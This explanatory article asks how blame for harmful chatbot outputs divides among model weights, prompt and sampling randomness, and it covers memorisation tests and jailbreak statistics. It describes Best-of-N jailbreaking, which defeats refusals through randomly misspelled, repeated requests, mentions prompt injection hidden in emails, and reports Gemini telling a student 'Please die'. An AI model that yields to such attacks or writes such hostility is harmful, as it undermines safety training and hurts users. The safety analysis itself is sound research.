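# Apportioning responsibility for harmful AI outputs between the model, the prompt and sampling randomness

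## How model, prompt and random sampling jointly produce an output

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and they usually do. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same request, because the software that picks its words uses random numbers.

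Suppose a user asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and it refuses. The user keeps sending the identical request, and on the 400th attempt the chatbot writes the instructions. One could blame the model for being capable of producing them, the user for asking 400 times, or bad luck, since neither the model nor the request changed between attempts 399 and 400. How much weight each explanation deserves depends partly on how the answer was produced.

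### From prompt to text

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, which is usually more than the user typed. The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, typically adds hidden instructions, and the software may add earlier messages or documents it has looked up. The software then splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The scores depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and computing them involves no randomness.

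Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with only four possible next tokens, each an action open to a customer-service system. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ (the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

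Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that spreads or sharpens the probabilities. The exponential makes every number positive and the division makes them add up to one. The same four scores give these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
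| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The last column matters most for rare bad outputs. The chance of a denial rises roughly a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom row, with the same model and prompt. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, but many systems cut off unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature of 1, the first three actions cover 98% of the probability, so top-p sampling with p at 0.95 makes a denial impossible.

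The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose range contains it. At temperature 1, the range for looking up the order is 0 to 0.637 and the range for denying the request is only the last 0.019, so a draw of 0.40 results in looking up the order and a draw of 0.99 results in a denial. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, which uses ordinary arithmetic to produce numbers with no visible pattern. A starting number, called the seed, determines the whole sequence.

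The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so a single early draw can affect everything after it. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, gives the example of a model that happens to begin its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No" and may then invent an elaborate explanation of why it isn't. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even 20 tokens allow about 10⁹⁴ different continuations.

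### Who controls the inputs

The weights, the prompt, the settings and the random numbers together determine the output. Hydari and Iqbal show this by imagining two copies of a model that share all four. Both copies compute the same probabilities for the first token and draw the same random number, so they pick the same token. They then continue from identical text, so the same reasoning applies to every later token. The argument assumes that both machines get the same arithmetic results, which real servers often do not. If that assumption holds, attempt 400 was as determined as the 399 before it, but it used different random numbers, which nobody chose for what they would produce.

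Different parties control the four inputs. The developer sets the weights by training the model. The operator and the user write the prompt, though a third party sometimes adds text to it without their permission. Russinovich and colleagues describe how a model summarising an email may follow instructions hidden in it.

Developers who called a model from their own software used to control the sampling settings, but control has been shifting to the provider, the company that runs the model as a service. Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k options from its Python library in August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In October it warned that requests that set them can fail on its new Claude Haiku 5.5. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus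 4.6. OpenAI also varies the available settings by model, particularly for its newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. People who use the ordinary chatbot have even less control over these settings.

Outsiders have even less control over the random numbers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed option that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic", but warns that changes to the company's systems may still alter the result. A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked the option as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

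Watermarking gives the provider more direct influence over sampling. Anthropic now marks much of Claude's text with a statistical pattern in word choice, which the Free Press Journal reports is meant to comply with the EU's AI Act. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, interprets the method as using a secret key and the preceding few tokens to produce the seed for choosing the next token. If that is right, the apparent randomness in a watermarked answer comes partly from a key that the provider holds. The provider could then in principle reconstruct more of the sampling than anyone else could, although this doesn't mean it picked the answer.

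### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

One way to remove randomness from sampling is to set the temperature to 0. The formula above would then divide by zero, so software instead always picks the highest-scoring token. Without a random draw, the same prompt should always give the same text.

On real servers, the same prompt often produces different outputs even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model from the Qwen family at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

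The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher, and the outputs then differ from that token on.

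The order of addition can change from one request to the next because servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software picks a different order for different batch sizes. An answer at temperature 0 can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation is instead that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found this to be mostly wrong for running language models, since the same multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result 1,000 times over. *LLM-42* (2026) also traces the problem to the combination of rounding and changing batches.

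Besides batching, the number and type of chips also change answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper. It found that reasoning models are affected most, because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, so it could also matter above temperature 0, when tokens are drawn at random.

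Software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size can fix this, and with it all 1,000 of the Feynman answers came out identical. The fix is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, its better version raised the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software packages that run models for many users have begun to adopt the approach, but it can't yet be relied on. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the same prompt giving different text alone and in a batch, and notes that people who use one model to grade another also rely on repeatability. Anthropic's *Glossary* tells customers that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic", whether they reach Claude directly or through another company's cloud.

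### Elicitation probability

Since one output depends on a draw, and sometimes on server traffic, researchers often study the chance of an output instead. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability: the chance that a fixed prompt, given to a fixed model at fixed settings, yields the behaviour in question. In symbols, for a prompt x,

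p(x) = E[B(o)], with o drawn from the model's outputs for x

where B(o) is 1 if output o shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and E stands for the average over all the outputs the model might give, weighted by their probability. The direct way to estimate it is to draw many completions (answers from the same prompt) and count the share that a judge, human or program, marks as harmful.

Jones and colleagues found that many prompts, including some the model nearly always refuses, have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, below 1 in 100. They use these probabilities to forecast failures after release. A tester who sends each of these prompts once will usually see a refusal.

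The elicitation probability depends on what counts as the behaviour. For dangerous chemicals, Jones and colleagues used three stand-ins: the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a key word within that sentence, and the share of sampled answers containing the key word anywhere. The first two need no sampling, because the model computes those probabilities directly. An elicitation probability can therefore be measured even if no one has ever sampled the harmful answer. The model, prompt and settings together determine this probability, and chance affects only which attempts produce the harmful answer.

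At temperature 0, every elicitation probability would be either 0 or 1 if the arithmetic were perfect. But in the Feynman test, the probability of "New York City" was about 0.8%, because of server traffic rather than random sampling. Attacks that rely on repeated attempts also still work at temperature 0, because the attacker can vary the prompt slightly each time.

Two quite different models can also have the same low average rate of harmful answers. Russinovich and colleagues make a similar point about recalling facts, where a 1% failure rate may mean that the model fails on 1% of draws however the question is worded, or that it always fails on 1% of wordings. If harmful answers follow the same patterns, a user of the first model has the same small chance of getting one whatever the wording, while a user of the second gets one every time with certain wordings. Telling the two apart requires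 knowing the model's disposition, the whole pattern of its elicitation probabilities across prompts, which a single output cannot show.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

The question about the 400th attempt is really several questions, because people use "responsible" in at least three senses.

One question is what caused the output. The chatbot might well have refused with different weights, a different prompt or different random numbers, so all three were causes. But only the random numbers (or the server's traffic) differed between attempt 399, which failed, and attempt 400, which succeeded, so only they can explain why the results differed.

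A safety tester treats the output as evidence about the model, and so about what it will do for other people. The tester cares about the elicitation probability, for this prompt and for others, and has little interest in the random draw that explained the difference between the two attempts.

The third is accountability, meaning who must pay, apologise or fix something because of the output. Random numbers can't do any of these, but a company that chose to sample at random or a person who kept sending the request can. Who is accountable depends on what caused the output, what duties each party had, and what each party knew or could have foreseen.

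A model can be responsible for an output in one sense but not in another. Suppose a user pastes dangerous instructions into the prompt and asks the model to return them with the spelling corrected. The model's weights are still a cause of the output. The output is no evidence that the model could have supplied the instructions itself, though it does show that the model will correct their spelling. Most people would hold the user mainly accountable, while some would add that the provider should have blocked the request.

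Two hypothetical models that can give the same harmful answer help quantify such disagreements. The plain request asks for that answer directly, and the pressured request surrounds the same question with text meant to overcome a refusal. The table gives the elicitation probability for each model and request, at the same settings.

| | Plain request | Pressured request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/10,000 | 1/5 |
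| Model B | 1/1,000,000 | 1/500 |

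## What one harmful output shows about the model

The pressured request makes the harmful answer 2,000 times as likely from either model, and Model A gives it 100 times as often as Model B on either request. Suppose someone posts a screenshot of the answer without saying which of the two models wrote it. If the user made a single attempt, the screenshot favours Model A by 100 to 1. But if the user sent the pressured request 1,000 times and posted a harmful answer once one appeared, Model A would almost certainly have produced one, and Model B would have done so about 86% of the time. The same screenshot then favours Model A by only about 1.16 to 1, so its strength as evidence about the model depends on the prompt and the number of attempts.

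### Disposition, capability and possibility

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensity" to mean much the same as "disposition" and contrast it with capability. More capability always helps with a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In one of their examples, a model that prefers red things has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

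A model's error rate depends on which prompts the tester chooses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that most existing measures of bias or toxicity reduce behaviour to one average, which shifts with the mix of prompts. They instead estimated each model's tendency from its performance on tasks that tolerate different amounts of that tendency. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and *EigenBench* (2025) also found tendencies that persist across prompts. Models seem to have measurable dispositions, but measuring one takes many prompts.

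A model is usually considered capable of an output if it produces that output with at least some minimum probability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a reasoning problem as within a model's reach only if the chance of solving it in one attempt is above a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, both hypothetical models are capable of the harmful answer on the pressured request and neither is on the plain one. With a threshold of 1 in 100, only Model A is capable of it, and only under pressure. Such a threshold makes sense for reasoning problems, where a model that is right once in 10,000 tries isn't much use, but it makes less sense for dangerous instructions, because a user may need only one success.

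Being able to produce an output at all is a much weaker property. A model that samples from its full vocabulary could in principle produce any text, but cutting off unlikely tokens rules out some texts. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on 50-token passages from Wikipedia entries that postdate its training. When the model could choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step, 89.6% of the passages had a probability of exactly zero. With the full vocabulary, every passage was possible. The weights were the same both times, so whether a model "could" say something may depend on a sampling setting.

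A program that picks tokens uniformly at random is the extreme case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whatever the prompt, it would write any particular 20-token threat with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and any particular 20-token birthday greeting with the same probability. If it did write a threat, that would be due entirely to chance and wouldn't help predict what the program would write next.

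A language model is far more likely than a monkey at a typewriter to write a particular passage of fluent English, and it can be far more likely again to write a passage it has memorised. It is therefore misleading to excuse a model's output, as people sometimes do, by saying that a monkey would also produce Shakespeare if it typed for long enough. A program that chose tokens at random would write a particular 50-token passage with a probability of about 10⁻²³⁵. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a Llama model was to continue a novel word for word for 50 tokens, using a novel published after the model was trained. Leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 10 quadrillion. Llama 3.1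 70B had seen the first Harry Potter book in training, and passages that it reproduces at least half the time cover 43% of that book's text.

### A one-in-a-million insult

A harder case is a model that is polite to nearly everyone but insults one ordinary user in a million. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dates a possible example to 13 November 2024. A student in Michigan was asking Google's chatbot Gemini about the difficulties older adults face. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini told him he was "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please."

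Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this response had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Some users on Reddit and other forums suspected that the student had manipulated the chatbot. He said he had done nothing to provoke it, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether manipulation could produce such a reply. Google's explanation emphasizes randomness, the forum users' emphasizes the prompt, and the student's account suggests the model was responsible, but people were choosing among these explanations based on a single output.

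"Non-sensical" is an odd description of a message that was fluent, addressed the reader as "human" and kept to one theme. A program picking words at random would essentially never write it. If the student's account is right, Gemini gave hostile messages a far higher probability in that conversation than random word choice would, because it had learned from human writing what such messages look like. But one reply can't show whether that probability was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

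Even a tiny probability is part of the model's disposition, and it matters when many people use the model. If a model insults the user in one of every million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would insult 100 people a day. Testing would probably miss a rate that low. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule that if a model never does something in K attempts, the true rate is below about 3/K with 95% confidence. After 128 clean attempts, the limit is 2.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean attempts.

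One observed insult gives only a rough estimate of how often a model produces insults, even when the number of conversations is known. If exactly one insult turned up in a million conversations, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 1 in 40 million to about 1 in 180,000. A viral screenshot doesn't come with a count of conversations, so the rate is even less certain.

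### The matched comparison

A very high elicitation probability can be uninformative too. A chatbot may well comply if a user asks it to repeat a threat word for word, but the user wrote the threat, so the output is no evidence that the model would threaten anyone without such a request. The elicitation probability may be close to 1 for prompts that contain the threat and close to 0 for all others.

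Researchers who study memorisation have worked on this problem in the most detail. They usually test whether a model has stored passages from its training data by checking whether it outputs them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which is a property of its outputs. If a user supplies the first line of a Harry Potter book and a chatbot repeats it, the chatbot has only copied the prompt, so the output doesn't show that the model memorised the line.

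The test in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* relies on a matched comparison. The researcher runs the same procedure on passages from the training data, called candidates, and on similar passages from after training ended, called controls, which the model cannot have memorised. The controls should match the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that might affect the result. The researcher typically gives the model the opening of each passage and scores the passage by the probability that the model continues with the exact words that follow.

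The scores then go into a formula for what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

Here N is the number of controls. Suppose there are 19, the highest scores 0.004, and the candidate scores 0.02. No control scores as high as the candidate, so p = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. If the candidate had scored 0.003 and only one control had scored higher, p would be 2/20, or 0.10.

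The formula works because a candidate the model had never seen would be just like the controls, so its score would be equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the ranking. It would come top by chance one time in 20. Calling a passage memorised whenever p is 0.05 or less therefore gives a false positive for at most 5% of unseen passages, however the scores are distributed.

The formula also limits how strong a claim can be. With 19 controls, p cannot fall below 0.05, even for a candidate that the model reproduces every time. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000, so at that rate a candidate had to beat the fifth-highest control score. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only as an average over possible sets of controls. For a single set of 5,000, the actual rate would usually fall between 0.03% and 0.20%. A candidate that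 fails the test may still be in the model's memory, since a different prompt might make the model reproduce it.

### What the test catches

To try the "repeat after me" case at scale, Cooper and colleagues asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to copy out 3,000 Wikipedia openings from its training data and, as controls, 3,000 later ones. It exactly reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the controls. Because the rates are so close, the result is not evidence of memorisation, though a researcher who tested only the training passages might have reported a 70% extraction rate. The test needs no special rule against such prompts, because anything that helps the model produce a text regardless of what it has learned will also raise the controls' scores. Controls are useful for the same reason in searches for short prompts that elicit a quotation, which can succeed on quotations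 from after the training cutoff.

Prompts can also give away the answer in less obvious ways. Cooper criticises a study which reported that specially trained models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of some books. The prompts contained plot summaries about half as long as the passages they described, with events in the original order. The study drew 100 answers for each passage and counted every match of five or more consecutive words. Cooper argues that a summary can supply many of the words and that five-word matches are often ordinary phrases. The usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. He accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, but without controls nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is genuine too. He published his criticism partly because people planning copyright lawsuits had asked him about the study.

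OLMo's Wikipedia results show how much length matters. Cooper and colleagues gave the base model 50-token openings, with no instruction to copy, and compared its continuations with the real text.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced at temperature 0 | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate from later passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Score needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate, with random sampling | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |

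For the 10-token continuations, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate (1.84 ÷ 7.54). Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation is therefore what the model would produce even on text it had never seen, though the rates don't identify which passages make up that quarter. The bottom row means that the probability needed to count as evidence depends on the kind of output: a 10-token continuation must be nearly certain, while a 50-token continuation can count with a probability below 1 in 100,000.

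The test's accuracy depends on its controls. Twelve of the 5,000 later passages contained older text that had probably been in the training data. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. Errors of this kind make the test underestimate memorisation, but controls that are inherently harder to predict than the candidates can produce false positives.

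### Memorised but out of reach

Evidence about a model can be strong even when the output will never appear. Cooper and colleagues paired books that Llama 3.1 70B had seen in training with later books by the same authors, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed quotations of older text from each later book and used the highest remaining score as the threshold for the earlier one. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ for *The Da Vinci Code* to 10⁻²⁷ for *The Hunger Games*. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but practically none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data. The thresholds don't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples.

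A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is evidence of memorisation, but nobody will ever see it by sampling. The chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is now the probability per attempt. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, which is the rule for clean tests run in reverse. For a probability of 10⁻²¹ that means 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand a second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

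Cooper and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for calling a text "extractably memorized". Its score must exceed the threshold from the matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must be able to produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies drops from 68.5% to 12.3%. The limit should also account for methods other than random sampling, because a systematic search through likely continuations, using about as much computation as 20 attempts per passage, recovered passages covering 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would not reliably produce.

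### From memorised text to harmful advice and hostility

Cooper and colleagues apply their test to memorised text, so extending it to other outputs is an argument by analogy. The main obstacle is finding controls. For memorised text, researchers can use the plentiful text written after the training cutoff, which the model cannot have seen. A cutoff date cannot provide a similar control for hostility, because people wrote insults long before language models existed, and any model trained on that writing has learned to produce them.

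For harmful advice, a partial substitute is to keep the prompt and change the content. If a long, leading prompt gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous diet, a tester could put invented diets that appear nowhere in the training data into the same prompt. If the chatbot recommends these just as often, the prompt is driving the recommendations, and the output shows that the model is easily led. That is a real disposition and may be dangerous, but it differs from having learned to favour the dangerous diet. The same swap could help with the scenarios that researchers stage to tempt models into misbehaving.

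The match would be imperfect, though. Developers train models to be careful with dangerous topics, which lowers the real diet's score but not the scores of the invented ones. The test might then miss harmful advice that the model has learned. The model might also be less likely to recommend an invented diet simply because it is unfamiliar, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

For hostility, comparing models may be more promising than comparing texts. Cooper and colleagues describe an older family of methods that test whether a model was trained on a passage by comparing the model with others trained without it. A tester could likewise give the student's conversation to Gemini and nine other chatbots, many times each, and rank them by how often they turn hostile. But with only ten models, the p-value could not go below 0.1, and the ranking argument works only if the models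 are interchangeable apart from the thing under test, which rival companies' products hardly are. The test would also show only whether Gemini is worse than its competitors, so it would not detect a fault they all shared.

There is also a selection problem. The false-positive guarantee requires the researcher to fix the procedure before seeing any scores and to choose candidates without regard to their scores. The Gemini reply became news because it was so extreme. If people have millions of conversations and share the worst reply, that reply will look extraordinary even if the model behaves as its makers expected.

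A hostile reply has no fixed wording, so nobody can compute the probability of one directly, as they can for an exact passage. Estimating it means sampling and judging many replies, which again takes millions of attempts when the rate is very low.

The attempt budget is easier to apply, since it needs no controls. For dangerous instructions, it is the number of attempts a determined user could make. For an unprovoked insult, it is the number of ordinary conversations, because nobody is trying to get the model to insult them. In the Gemini case, the most direct evidence would come from rerunning the same conversation many times with the same model and settings. Google was in the best position to do this. An outsider who tried it later would have been testing a system that Google said it had already changed.

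## Jailbreaking by repeated attempts

People can test or attack a chatbot by sending it the same request many times. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks depend on clever wording, but some depend mostly on the number of attempts. Researchers have turned prompt changes and random sampling on and off separately to measure how much each contributes to these attacks.

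### The 2024 experiment

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a method that sends a harmful request repeatedly, until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. Each attempt makes random changes, called augmentations, to the request's spelling and capitalisation while keeping it readable. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for safety testing, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request at a temperature of 1. A program judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand the ones it flagged.

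The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.6% (one request out of 159) when each request was sent once without changes, and 78% with up to 10,000 augmented attempts per request. A request counts as a success if at least one attempt works, so a rate of 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were harmful.

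| Attempts allowed per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 49% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 74% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 89% | 50% |

These models are now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. Hughes and colleagues' comparisons between versions of the attack are still useful because they bear on whether the prompt or the sampling explains the attack's success.

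### Switching off one factor at a time

In one test, the researchers removed the augmentation and sent each original request, unchanged, up to 500 times at temperature 1. On the three models in their main comparison, the augmented attack succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain resending did.

Another experiment kept the augmentation but set the temperature to 0. The success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Resending unchanged requests at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rounding on the servers can still change an answer at temperature 0, but Hughes and colleagues think it contributed little.

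Changing the prompt therefore mattered more than sampling for most of these models. To check whether the attack works by finding altered prompts that reliably defeat the model's training, the researchers sent each successful prompt again 100 times. The table gives the average share of harmful answers.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
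| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

On every model, a prompt that had succeeded once at temperature 1 usually failed when resent. At temperature 0, individual prompts tended to succeed almost every time or fail almost every time, so an average success rate near 50% mostly means that about half of the prompts were of each type. The successful prompts had no obvious common feature. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the augmentations that worked and the content of the request, and the models they used to compare successful and failed prompts identified no difference.

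The number of attempts needed also depends on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with different seeds gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models agree nearly as well as rankings from repeat runs on the same model. A model with a defence called circuit breaking was an exception, with correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others.

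The number of attempts was much less consistent than the ranking. The same request could take ten or a hundred times as many attempts in one run as in another.

### The arithmetic for one request

Luck alone would produce much of that variation. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as for drawing a memorised passage:

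1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The hypothetical Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the harmful answer each time it receives the plain request. Over 10,000 attempts, its chance of giving at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For Model B, which has a one in a million chance per attempt, the figure is about 1%.

When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−pN), so the risk depends only on the product of p and N. A prompt that makes the harmful answer 2,000 times as likely therefore raises the risk about as much as making 2,000 times as many attempts. On Model B, five attempts at the pressured request carry the same 1% risk as 10,000 attempts at the plain one.

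The formula also shows how unreliable a single count of attempts is. If p is 1 in 1,000, about one run in 20 produces the harmful answer within the first 51 attempts, and another one in 20 needs roughly 3,000 or more. Someone who succeeded on attempt 50 may have been lucky or may have found an easy request, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

If the attacker draws a new augmentation for each attempt, p is the average probability over all possible augmentations. The attempts are still independent, so the formula still holds. It fails if the attacker learns from earlier refusals, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, or if the provider blocks the account after a few hundred attempts.

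### Averaging over easy and hard requests

The formula describes one request, and it gives very inaccurate results for a whole test set if every request is treated as equally hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41% after 100 attempts. If p were the same for all 159 requests, it would be about 0.5%, and the success rate after 1,000 attempts would be 99.5% rather than the actual 63%.

A hypothetical test set of five requests shows why. The chance that a single attempt succeeds ranges from 1 in 10 for the easiest request to 1 in 100,000 for the hardest.

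| Attempts | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 93% |

With repeated attempts, each request goes from unlikely to succeed to nearly certain to succeed quite quickly. The average success rate across requests climbs slowly, by about 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts, because each increase mostly adds one more request that is nearly certain to succeed, while the harder ones remain unlikely to.

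Hughes and colleagues found that the average followed a fairly simple rule:

−log(success rate) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants fitted for each model. This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side (with natural logarithms) was 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so it roughly halved each time. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rates after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text, and the predictions were usually too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

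The power law is puzzling at first, because each further attempt at a single request shrinks the chance that every attempt has failed by the same factor, 1 − p. That is exponential decay, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the data from the best-of-N experiment. They found the expected exponential decay on individual requests and showed that the power law comes from the mix of requests.

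Let f(p) describe how common requests with success probability p are. The average failure rate after N attempts is

∫ (1 − p)ᴺ f(p) dp

For large N, the attack has already succeeded on every request with a sizeable p, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that near zero f(p) is approximately Cpᵇ⁻¹, for some constants C and b. Replacing (1 − p)ᴺ with e^(−pN) gives

average failure rate ≈ C ∫ e^(−pN) pᵇ⁻¹ dp = C Γ(b) N⁻ᵇ

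The last step substitutes u = pN, which brings N⁻ᵇ outside the integral. The remaining integral doesn't depend on N and equals Γ(b), the gamma function. When the failure rate is small, it nearly equals −log(success rate), so this is the power law that Hughes and colleagues saw. A small b means the test set has many extremely hard requests, which makes the success rate rise slowly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law can arise only if f has this shape near zero. This explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original experiment, with a failure rate that fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline in the average failure rate.

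The exponent b therefore depends partly on the test set. A tester who removed the hardest requests would get a steeper curve from the same model.

### The dispute over the curve

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so testers would like to predict large attacks from small ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero it has the shape that produces a power law, and α takes the place of b. After n attempts at each request, they fit the distribution and predict the failure rate after N attempts:

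predicted failure rate at N = (failure rate at n) × (n/N)^α

If all 100 attempts fail for 40% of requests and α is 0.3, for example, all 1,000 attempts should fail for about 20%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for one request, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its error is larger because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed.

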